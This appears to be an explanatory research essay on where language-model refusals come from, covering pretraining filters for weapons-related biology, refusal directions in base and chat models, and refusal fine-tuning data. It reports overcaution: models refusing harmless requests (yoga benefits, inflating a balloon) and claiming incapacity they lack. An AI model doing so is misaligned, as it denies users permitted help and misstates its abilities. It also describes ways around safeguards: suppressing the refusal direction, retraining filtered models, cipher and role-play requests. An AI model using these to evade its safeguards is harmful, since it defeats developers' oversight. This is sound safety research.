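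How much a model learns from a text can depend on the rest of the corpus. When seven out of every eight training tokens came from uninformative "junk" text, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored 20 times less than they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than they had after 100 exposures to clean data. Adding a special token to the start of the useful passages reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A website's name at the top of a page could have the same effect.

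*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that this competition can produce a sharp threshold. The team mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up between 10 and 25 percent of the mixture, the models learned almost none of them. Above 30 percent, accuracy began to climb. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20 percent share, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

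Their explanation is that training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus, so a model's limited capacity goes to whatever lowers that average most. If a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of the model's predictions, storing one more bit about it lowers the average penalty by about *f*. The model learns the fact only if *f* is larger than the reduction from using that bit for ordinary web text. That reduction shrinks as models grow, because a large model has already learned the common patterns. If the penalty on web text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *A*/*M*ᵅ, then one extra bit of capacity lowers it by α*A*/*M*ᵅ⁺¹, and the threshold for *f* falls at the same rate.

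Gu and colleagues used the way the penalty on web text fell to predict that the threshold would be inversely proportional to *M* to the power 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. In the released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models also reliably knew facts about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

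The theory also predicts that a model may learn more from less text if each fact appears more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the 1.28 million biographies in its training mixture. After the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the others more often, the model reached 37 percent accuracy. A small model might therefore learn little about a subject from a lot of text if each detail appears only once or twice.

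Skills have thresholds too, and Gu and colleagues found one for calculating the slope of a line. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OLMo 2, an open family of models, on questions comparing two things. The versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to make the comparison properly, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did and relied on shortcuts such as how common each name was. Larger models also seem to learn more from each exposure. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of models that learn to match search queries to web pages, reports that the benefit of an exposure depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of pages.

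A small model could easily fail to learn a topic that a large model learns from the same corpus. Large models also train on more text. A fact that appears once in every billion tokens appears about 15,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion, well beyond the 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A fact that appears once in every trillion tokens appears only 15 times, and a model is much less certain to learn it. General knowledge about explosives or computer intrusion is probably in the first group, while a working procedure posted on two obscure forums is in the second.

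### Removing hazardous biology from the corpus

Removing a whole subject from the corpus is a more direct way to measure what the corpus teaches about it. Rathi and Radford removed medicine token by token, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project removed weapons-related biology. EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only which documents were included.

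The project's "strong" filter removed every document that its word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the main corpus, or about 35 million documents. The "weak" filter removed the same documents from the main corpus, but in the final 50 billion tokens it used the project's classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

The researchers then tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Its questions are harmless, and researchers use them as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should get 25 percent right, but always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the roughly 1,270 questions without seeing the question. EleutherAI therefore reported scores on the other 868 separately.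 It also ran a version in which the model doesn't see the list of options. The model gives a probability to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| With the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
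| MMLU (general school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

When the options were hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On the harder multiple-choice questions, the filter removed a little under half of the model's advantage over chance, perhaps because a model that sees the options can rule some out with ordinary biology. The loss doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with tests, since extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents improved both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points.

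The unfiltered model must have learned what the filtered models did not by training on the documents that the filter removed. The corpus therefore contained enough text on this subject to teach a fairly small model, which counts against the knowledge claim. But the model did not learn very much. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so the unfiltered model's score of 36.3 percent means that it could answer about 15 percent without guessing. EleutherAI had also added extra scientific text to the final phase, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score, so the model might have learned less from ordinary web text alone.

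### Putting the knowledge back

To teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, EleutherAI next trained them further on the scientific papers that the test's questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. EleutherAI reports that their scores rose but remained noticeably below the original unfiltered model's. Training on the 80,000 removed documents that its classifier rated most relevant raised scores less than training on the same number of tokens from the papers.

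A few hundred million tokens of dense, highly relevant text did not bring a 6.9-billion-parameter model up to the level of one trained on the whole corpus, which is probably the best evidence for the knowledge claim in any of these experiments. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter had taken about 42 billion tokens out of the main corpus, well over a hundred times as much. Most of that text must have been only loosely related to weapons, but the model seems to have needed a lot of it. Further training on a finished model is not equivalent to including the same text in pretraining, so the comparison can't show exactly how much is enough.

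The project also compared missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge. The researchers trained some models on the full corpus and then put them through circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes a hazardous subject. These models did badly on WMDP at first, but their scores quickly recovered after they were trained on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models gained nothing from the same articles, since they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

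EleutherAI did not turn these models into assistants, so the experiment can't show whether the filtered models would refuse more often. When a test required an answer, the filtered models chose a wrong one about three-quarters of the time.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They scored every document in a pretraining corpus with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the same number of documents. The filtered model scored 30.8 percent on WMDP questions, and an unfiltered one scored 33.7 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction.

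Guessing gets 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the filter probably removed between 28 and 39 percent of that advantage. Dividing one raw score by the other gives a fall of only 9 percent because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

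The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. While building it, the researchers compared several classifiers on made-up test documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. This two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. The smaller classifier worked better alone, possibly because real web pages don't look much like the test documents.

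Several things may explain why the reduction is smaller than EleutherAI's. EleutherAI took its list of terms from the collection of papers behind the test questions, so its filter matched the test closely. Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapon and had to leave ordinary science in the data. Two-thirds of the model's advantage remained after filtering, which suggests that much of the knowledge tested is in text that no classifier would label dangerous, such as chemistry courses and articles on vaccines.

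Both experiments suggest that the models had been learning something from the removed text. But the unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it can't have learned much about the subject. Chen and colleagues describe that model only as medium-sized. A defender of the knowledge claim could fairly say that neither experiment began with a model that had learned the subject well.

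### What released models know

Models that people actually use have learned more. EleutherAI also tested several open models on the WMDP biology questions. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant from Meta that is only slightly larger than EleutherAI's own models but had far more training. It got 72 percent of all the questions right, 65 percent without the easily guessed ones, and 46 percent with the answer options hidden.

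For two model families, EleutherAI tested both the base model and the assistant its developer made from it. The OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion parameters scored 67 percent on the full set, and the assistant scored 66. For Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the base model scored 61 and the assistant 64. Post-training left this knowledge almost unchanged. The test is multiple choice with no option to decline, so these scores measure what an assistant knows, not whether it would tell a user.

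None of these models is large. Developers assess whether their biggest models could help someone with little training to make a weapon, and by mid-2025 three leading companies no longer treated the answer as a clear no. EleutherAI quotes Google DeepMind's warning that successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for such help within months. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" significant assistance from Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These precautions don't prove that any of the models could have given such help, but a company has little reason to take them for a model that has learned nothing about the subject. Models have also become much more capable since then.

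EleutherAI also lists the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, among those that mention removing harmful text from the pretraining data. Developers don't say how much they removed, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how well its filter worked. Even with the filter, Anthropic could not rule out that the model knew enough to be dangerous.

The public evidence is weaker for operational detail. WMDP tests background knowledge, such as which viral vectors can infect non-dividing cells, so a model could answer every question correctly without being able to guide anyone through a procedure. The knowledge claim is false for the science around weapons, at least for models of ordinary size, but it may still be true for the rarest practical details.

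### Looking facts up and working them out

A common objection to filtering training data is that it matters less as models improve. An assistant with a search tool can find what was left out, and a model that reasons well can work out missing facts from related ones. Jeff Wu expected this in 2021.

There is good evidence for the part about searching. Filtering removes facts, but the model can still read and use a text on the same subject. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without it, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Kandpal and colleagues had seen the same effect with trivia in 2022. Models given the relevant Wikipedia paragraph no longer did worse on rare facts.

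The evidence that models can infer facts missing from their training data is weaker. The two-thirds of the advantage that remained after Anthropic's filtering could come from such inference or from relevant documents the filter missed. Larger and more recent models are presumably better at it, but neither filtering experiment tested them.

Defenders of filtering can reasonably reply that a model can't deduce some facts, such as which mutation appeared in a particular experiment, and has to find them in writing. EleutherAI similarly suggests that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contain it. Search is also easier to control than memory, since a company could give trusted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Restricting access doesn't help once a model's parameters are public, because anyone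 can then supply the papers. When EleutherAI combined further training with abstracts in the prompt, none of its defences held.

The objection is a problem for the scarcity explanation whichever side is right about filtering. If an assistant refuses a question because its training data contained too little on the subject, connecting it to a search engine would supply the missing text, and many of its refusals should disappear without any change to its training.

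## Refusals in models that have had no safety training

Several base models refuse a good share of harmful requests, so pretraining alone can produce refusals. The models might refuse because the pretraining corpus contains too little on the subject, or because it contains examples of people and chatbots turning requests down.

### The refusal direction

Much of the work on this question relies on a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). At each layer, a model's activation for a token is a long list of numbers. The researchers ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

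**r** = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

This difference, **r**, is the refusal direction. Its value depends on the layer and token where the researchers measure it, so they tried many combinations of the two on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best with few side effects.

Adding **r** to a model's activations strengthens the direction, and the model refuses more. To suppress the direction, a researcher removes from each activation **x** the part that lies along **r**:

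**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **r̂**) **r̂**,

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers and **r̂** were (1, 0), the activation (3, 5) would become (0, 5). The model then refuses less. Arditi and colleagues found both effects across 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, suppression reduced refusals of harmful requests from 95 percent to 1 percent. When they strengthened the direction in Gemma 7B, it refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

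Suppressing a direction doesn't teach a model anything, so a model that lacked the knowledge should give bad answers afterwards. Some answers were bad, such as Gemma 7B's bomb tutorial, which was a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. But Llama 3 70B wrote a competent blackmail letter. Many refused requests, such as those for blackmail letters, need no rare knowledge, so scarce training text is not a plausible reason for refusing them.

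The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger", as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Later work, including *HARC* (2026), finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

In an appendix, the researchers looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the base models, as in the chat models, activations were much more similar to the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to use a distinction the base model has already learned. A model could hardly learn that distinction from a corpus with almost nothing on harmful subjects, though a little text may be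 enough.

The same appendix states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. However, the researchers gave the base models only the instruction and a line break, so nothing marked the text that followed as a reply.

### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and two colleagues used a different prompt. They wrote each request as a dialogue, with labels for the user and the assistant, so that the natural continuation was the assistant's reply. They tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion) on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "As an AI".

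On average the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Both kinds of model refused only 3 percent of the harmless requests. Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read like a chatbot's. The exact rates aren't reliable, because a small change to the prompt can alter a base model's replies a lot, but the gap between harmful and harmless requests is too large to be an accident.

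Kissane and colleagues then extracted a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model, and applied both to the base model. Adding either direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent and also made the base models refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, suppressing either direction removed most refusals. The team concluded that post-training had reinforced a mechanism that these two models already had.

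That conclusion now looks too strong. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base model to assistant. Adding the assistant's own direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse 75 percent of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 9 percent. For Qwen 1.5 the figures were 68 and 27 percent. The choice of layer or token can't explain these gaps, because both directions came from the same layer and token position in each model family.

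Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones, and the finished assistant refused 98 percent of harmful ones. Suppressing the assistant's own refusal direction reduced that last figure to 1 percent, while suppressing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95 percent.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a base model can respond to an assistant's refusal direction even if a different direction is behind its own refusals. Post-training probably adds a good deal on top of an existing ability to recognize harm.

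### Two models from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began posting its replies online, including its refusals. A model trained on later web pages may refuse because it is imitating those posts. LLaMA 1 avoids this problem because all of its web text is from before ChatGPT's release.

Kissane and colleagues found that LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations. When they added the base model's own refusal direction on harmless requests, the model often gave "incompetent refusals", in which it claimed to be incapable of doing the task, as one would expect if refusals came from scarce training data.

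The directions also transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna. Adding Vicuna's direction still made LLaMA 1 refuse, but suppressing either model's direction hardly reduced LLaMA 1's refusals. Vicuna refused less when its own direction was suppressed, but not when LLaMA 1's was. Refusals in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its poor general ability could explain some of the difference.

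A commenter on the post suggested trying Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. According to the reply, the 12-billion-parameter version refused 13 percent of harmful requests, although it often produced nonsense. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus released in 2020, so ChatGPT's replies can't be the source of its refusals either.

Pythia's refusals depended heavily on the prompt. The 13 percent came from a plain dialogue format. With Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a conversation with an assistant who gives helpful and polite answers, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming it was unable to comply. The comment gives no figure for harmless requests with this introduction, so Pythia may have refused nearly everything.

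### Where the refusals could come from

Chatbot transcripts are the most obvious source of refusals in newer models. They explain why a base model would write "As an AI", which few people had reason to write before chatbots became popular. They do not explain refusals in LLaMA 1, Pythia or the base version of Llama 2. Llama 2's training data ends in September 2022, and Qi and colleagues had already found that its base version refuses. Text from older chatbots may have contributed, but there was far less of it online.

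Developers can also add chatbot text themselves. The researcher Lawrence Chan and other commenters objected that some of these models were hardly "base". Chan pointed out that the Qwen2 base models, whose pretraining included instruction data, follow chat formats reliably and score about as well on standard tests as the finished assistants. He suspected that Qwen 1.5, whose training data is not documented, had learned from similar data. Such data may include refusals even if nobody intended it as safety training, whereas *Safety Pretraining* adds refusals on purpose.

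For Gemma 2, Chan guessed that filtering was more important than chatbot text. A filter could increase refusals by removing passages in which someone complies with a harmful request and keeping passages in which someone declines, which would make declining the more likely continuation. This explanation is closer than the others to the claim that scarce data causes refusals, because removing text would lead to them. But the scarce text would be examples of compliance, and the filter could increase refusals even if the corpus contained thousands of news reports and court judgments about bomb-making.

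Chan withdrew his comment after thinking about LLaMA 1's refusals, since that model had refused without ChatGPT's replies in its web data. He still thought it plausible that filtered data and chatbot text are a large part of why newer base models refuse more eloquently. That seems right. Text from before ChatGPT can be enough to make a model refuse, but the model learns the wording from newer text, which probably also makes it refuse more often. A refusal rate combines the effects of both.

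The remaining possible source of these refusals is ordinary human writing. People who work as assistants turn down improper requests, in fiction and in life, and a model that continues a dialogue has to predict what such a person would say. One commenter added that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Pythia's response to Vicuna's introduction fits this explanation, because the introduction mainly describes what kind of speaker is about to reply. However, a commenter who searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's found none. This is not a serious objection, since a model can combine a polite tone from one kind of text with a refusal from another, but it leaves the explanation without direct evidence.

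### Models with open training data

Olmo 3, whose training data is public, allows a better check. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the 7-billion-parameter base model on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" With a plain dialogue format, the model refused 56.3 percent of the unsafe requests and 5.5 percent of the safe ones. A classifier judged the whole reply instead of looking for stock phrases, so these figures are more reliable than the older ones. Because the safe and unsafe requests have similar wording, the model was probably not just reacting to words like "kill".

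To look for possible sources of the refusals in the training data, the researchers collected 1,800 documents containing a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some came from the main pretraining corpus and some from the smaller, more selective mix used after it. When the researchers made the base model begin its reply with "I'm sorry", its activations became more similar to those produced by these documents, and it refused 99 percent of unsafe requests and 89 percent of safe ones. The similarity doesn't prove that the model learned to refuse from these documents, and people write "I'm sorry" for many other reasons.

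The same study includes a stronger experiment, on mathematics. The word "Okay" opens 83 percent of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo's training mix, and starting a reply with it makes the base model reason more carefully. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mix and repeated that part of the training. When replies opened with "Chicken", accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent. The opening of a reply therefore affects the rest of it because of the text that followed that opening in training. The same is probably true of "I'm sorry", though the team did not test this by removing or editing refusals and retraining the model. Such a test might not give a clear answer unless it covered the whole corpus. "Okay" still worked after the team deleted it from the mix, apparently because the model had learned the association earlier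 in pretraining.

Olmo's developers add instruction data only after the main pretraining stage, so it helps to know when refusals first appear. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured refusals at each stage of Olmo's training and in several other base models. They wrote the beginning of a compliant answer to each harmful request, let the model continue, and searched the continuation for words of refusal or caution, such as a warning that something is illegal. They repeated the test after pruning, which here means setting to zero a small set of parameters that contribute most to harmful replies.

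| Model | Refusal or caution | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 13% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after main pretraining | 33% | 8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after added instructions and reasoning | 45% | 13% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after training on long documents | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 96% |

These figures aren't comparable with those from XSTest, because the compliant opening discourages refusals while counting every warning raises the total. Within the table, though, Olmo's rate is already 33 percent before its developers add the instruction data, and it rises by about half over the next two stages.

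The pruning results suggest that the 33 percent includes few firm refusals. If a model has learned to refuse, damaging its ability to give harmful answers should make it refuse more often, as happened in both Qwen models. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen's pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. In the first two Olmo versions, pruning instead removed most of the matches, many of which may have been warnings inside replies that otherwise complied. Only the last of the three versions, which had seen a lot of text that resembles an assistant's, still tended to refuse after pruning.

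Chatbot text and instruction data probably account for most of the firm, fluent refusals in recent base models. Older human text seems able to produce weaker and less consistent refusals. Measuring how much each source contributes would require removing one while keeping everything else the same, and no published experiment has done this.

### What a claim of incapacity is worth

LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals offer the best argument here that scarce training data causes refusals. People who don't know something often say so, which could explain how a scarcity of text on a subject leads to refusal. One co-author of the post guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. If they tend to follow questions on unfamiliar subjects, a base model might learn to produce them whenever a subject is unfamiliar to it, even without safety training.

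A base model predicts what a speaker would say, so it may output "I don't know how" even if it could have predicted the right answer from a better-informed speaker. LLaMA 1 shows that a model can claim to be unable to do something it can do. Adding a vector to its activations made it output claims that it was unable to fulfil everyday requests it would normally have attempted, although the vector had not removed any of its training data.

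Changes to the text a model is given can also greatly change how often it refuses, even though its training data stays the same. Pythia went from refusing 13 percent of harmful requests to refusing all of them when the researchers added a short introduction to the prompt. Its knowledge of the subjects was the same in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the increase. Olmo 3 is even more sensitive. Wang and colleagues made it begin its replies with "Okay". When a full stop and a blank line came before the word, so that it started a new paragraph, the model refused 82 percent of unsafe requests and gave harmful replies to 0.2 percent. When only a space came before it, those figures were 38 and 42 percent. The classifier counted replies as harmful even if they only began to comply, so these results don't show that the model had good answers to give.

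Without the introduction, Pythia, which had learned from a much smaller corpus than the newer models, refused less than they did and produced more nonsense, as ignorant models usually do. If thin coverage were the main cause of refusals, one would expect the model with the least training to refuse the most. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers did not all use the same requests.

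These results don't rule out a smaller role for scarcity. The harmless requests in these tests were mostly everyday ones, such as describing two benefits of going to college, so the harmful requests may also have been less familiar. A low refusal rate on everyday requests therefore can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of unfamiliarity. If base models also often refused harmless requests about equally rare subjects, that would support the claim that scarcity causes refusals, at least in base models.

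## How post-training teaches refusal, and with how many examples

Base models refuse some harmful requests, but finished assistants refuse far more of them. Developers close most of that gap by training models on examples of refusals, and a few hundred examples can have a large effect. That is too little text to change what a model knows about burglary or explosives. Researchers can therefore vary the number and wording of the examples to measure the effect of refusal training while the amount of training data on these topics stays almost fixed.

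### A few hundred examples

The best-known measurement is in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), and researchers still reuse its data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 1 on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with good responses. The resulting model followed almost any instruction. They read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. These came from questions that people had written to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful replies. GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses to them, most of which were refusals. As few as 100 examples made the model's responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. The model's scores on general tests barely changed. The published sample refusals are up to about 50 words long, so 500 of them would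 total at most about 25,000 words.

Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests Kissane and colleagues gave it. Training on ordinary instructions seems to have removed most of those refusals, and a few hundred examples brought refusals back. The comparison is rough, because the results come from two teams that used different requests and prompts. Still, both steps seem to have changed the model's behaviour a lot, though neither taught it much about crime.

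Adding more examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000 examples, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

The phrasing of the examples mattered too. Some models were trained on refusals of questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on refusals of the same requests written as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. If a model refused because it knew nothing about burglary, the phrasing should make no difference.

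Examples can also teach a model to claim ignorance. Bianchi and colleagues quote an exchange from a public collection of Anthropic conversations. A user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a shop, and the assistant replies that it is "not familiar with stealing convenience store items". Replies claiming not to understand are common in the collection, and MPT-7B-Chat, which was trained partly on it, often responded to malicious instructions in the same way.

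Developers generally use far more than a few hundred examples. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, for instance, includes about 110,000 safety prompts. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get around their models. The extra examples may therefore mostly help with reworded requests and finer distinctions.

### Refusals without the requests

Fine-tuning normally trains a model on requests followed by responses. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) introduces response tuning, which trains a base model on responses alone, so that it learns what an assistant's replies look like.

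The team took 1,000 ordinary responses, added as many as 500 refusals from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, and compared the results with those of normal fine-tuning on requests and responses. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B, with ordinary responses from the Alpaca dataset. The figures for harmful requests are averages over four tests.

| Refusals added | Harmful requests refused: normal fine-tuning | Harmful requests refused: responses only | Harmless requests refused: normal fine-tuning | Harmless requests refused: responses only |
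|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 42% | 7% | 17% |
| 100 | 86% | 70% | 19% | 16% |
| 200 | 92% | 79% | 36% | 21% |
| 500 | 92% | 88% | 28% | 32% |

With 500 refusals in its fine-tuning data, the model trained on responses alone refused nearly as many harmful requests as the normally trained one. Its fine-tuning had never paired a refusal with a request, so it had to connect the two using what it had learned in pretraining. The wording of the refusals helped, because the text of each one included what was being declined and why. The method worked less well with two other sets of ordinary responses, where the refusal rate reached only 65 and 72 percent with 500 refusals.

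Base models can do something similar without any change to their parameters. An and colleagues gave two base models a prompt that described a safe, helpful assistant and included four sample responses, one of them a refusal. The models' replies scored about as well on safety and other measures as when the prompt also included the requests those responses answered.

Such a small number of examples is probably enough only because the model has already learned during pretraining to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as the results of Arditi and colleagues also suggested.

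### The apology and the reason

A typical refusal in these datasets opens with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful queries, again from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, and varied only the responses to the harmful queries.

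The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with requests from two harmful test sets (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two harmless ones with similar wording (XSTest and OKTest). A good model would score low on the first two and high on the others.

| Responses used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
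| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied statements and rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |

Training on rationales alone, without the apology, raised the model's answer rate on harmless XSTest questions from 39 to 71 percent. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts refused, while the model trained on rationales alone gave step-by-step instructions. Dropping the apology also made the model slightly less safe, raising its compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 2 to 6 percent. On tests that include disguised harmful requests, the two versions did about equally well.

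A stock opening probably causes false refusals because a model can predict it from very little of the request. If every response to a harmful query begins with the same words, the model only has to learn when to produce them, and in a set of 256 queries a word like "kill" is often enough to predict that. A rationale about counterfeiting starts differently from one about arson, so the model has to use more of the request to predict its first words. The result for "Thank you for asking!" supports this explanation, because the phrase has nothing to do with danger but caused almost as many false refusals as the apology.

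Kim and Kim also examined which words in the harmless XSTest questions most affected each model's output. In the model trained on rationales alone, these words were relevant to the question's meaning in 78 of 79 cases. In the model trained on both parts, they were relevant in only 7 cases, and in 48 they were risky-sounding words.

Kim and Kim then tried to create false refusals for particular words. They chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", each of which appeared in about 51 of the 256 harmful queries. They trained five versions of the model, each with the refusal statement included only for queries containing one of the words and rationales alone for the rest. They tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word.

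Each version answered fewer of the questions containing its own word than the model trained only on rationales did. For "shoot", the share fell from 88 to 72 percent, while the other four versions stayed at 88 to 90 percent. The shares for "steal" and "drug" fell by 12 and 10 points. The largest drop was for "money", from 60 to 36 percent, but the other four versions also fell to 42 percent on those questions, so most of it can't be due to the word. The results for "shoot", "steal" and "drug" are more convincing than those for "money" and "kill", where the differences from the other versions were only about three questions out of 50.

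These false refusals do involve scarce data, but the scarcity is in the refusal examples. Llama 3.1 was surely trained on plenty of text about balloons and photography. But its fine-tuning data contained 256 harmful queries and probably very few harmless ones that use the same words, so the model had little besides the words themselves to base a refusal on. Bianchi and colleagues had suspected the same problem in their own experiment. The obvious remedy would be to add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, which would not require any more text about the forbidden subjects.

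*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless wording in harmful training examples. The researchers extract a trigger by removing the explicitly harmful words from an example. In the model's activations, harmless queries that the model refuses are closer to these triggers than harmless queries that it accepts are.

### Training methods and single examples

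The training method also affects how a model refuses. In a 2026 comparison, researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on the same 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety examples, using three methods in turn. These were plain imitation, imitation with written-out reasoning added to the responses, and a form of preference training. In all three models, plain imitation and preference training produced similar refusal directions, while imitation with reasoning produced a different one.

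Plain imitation left Llama and Gemma easier to fool with role-play and similar tricks. Qwen mostly resisted those tricks under every method but was vulnerable to requests written in a simple cipher. For each base model, the pretraining corpus was the same under all three methods, so pretraining coverage can't explain the differences between methods. The methods were not perfectly matched, however, because the reasoning was extra text written by a stronger model.

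Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated the effects of individual training examples. They studied 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful replies to harmless ones, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which is already an assistant. They first broke the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to some kind of text, such as requests for violent scenes. They then fitted a formula that predicts how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't":

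log *p*("I can't") ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₅*x*₇₅,

where each *x* is the strength of one of 75 features and each *w* is its weight. For each example, they took a single small training step, measured the model again, and calculated how the weights would change. A higher weight means that the feature now counts more towards refusal.

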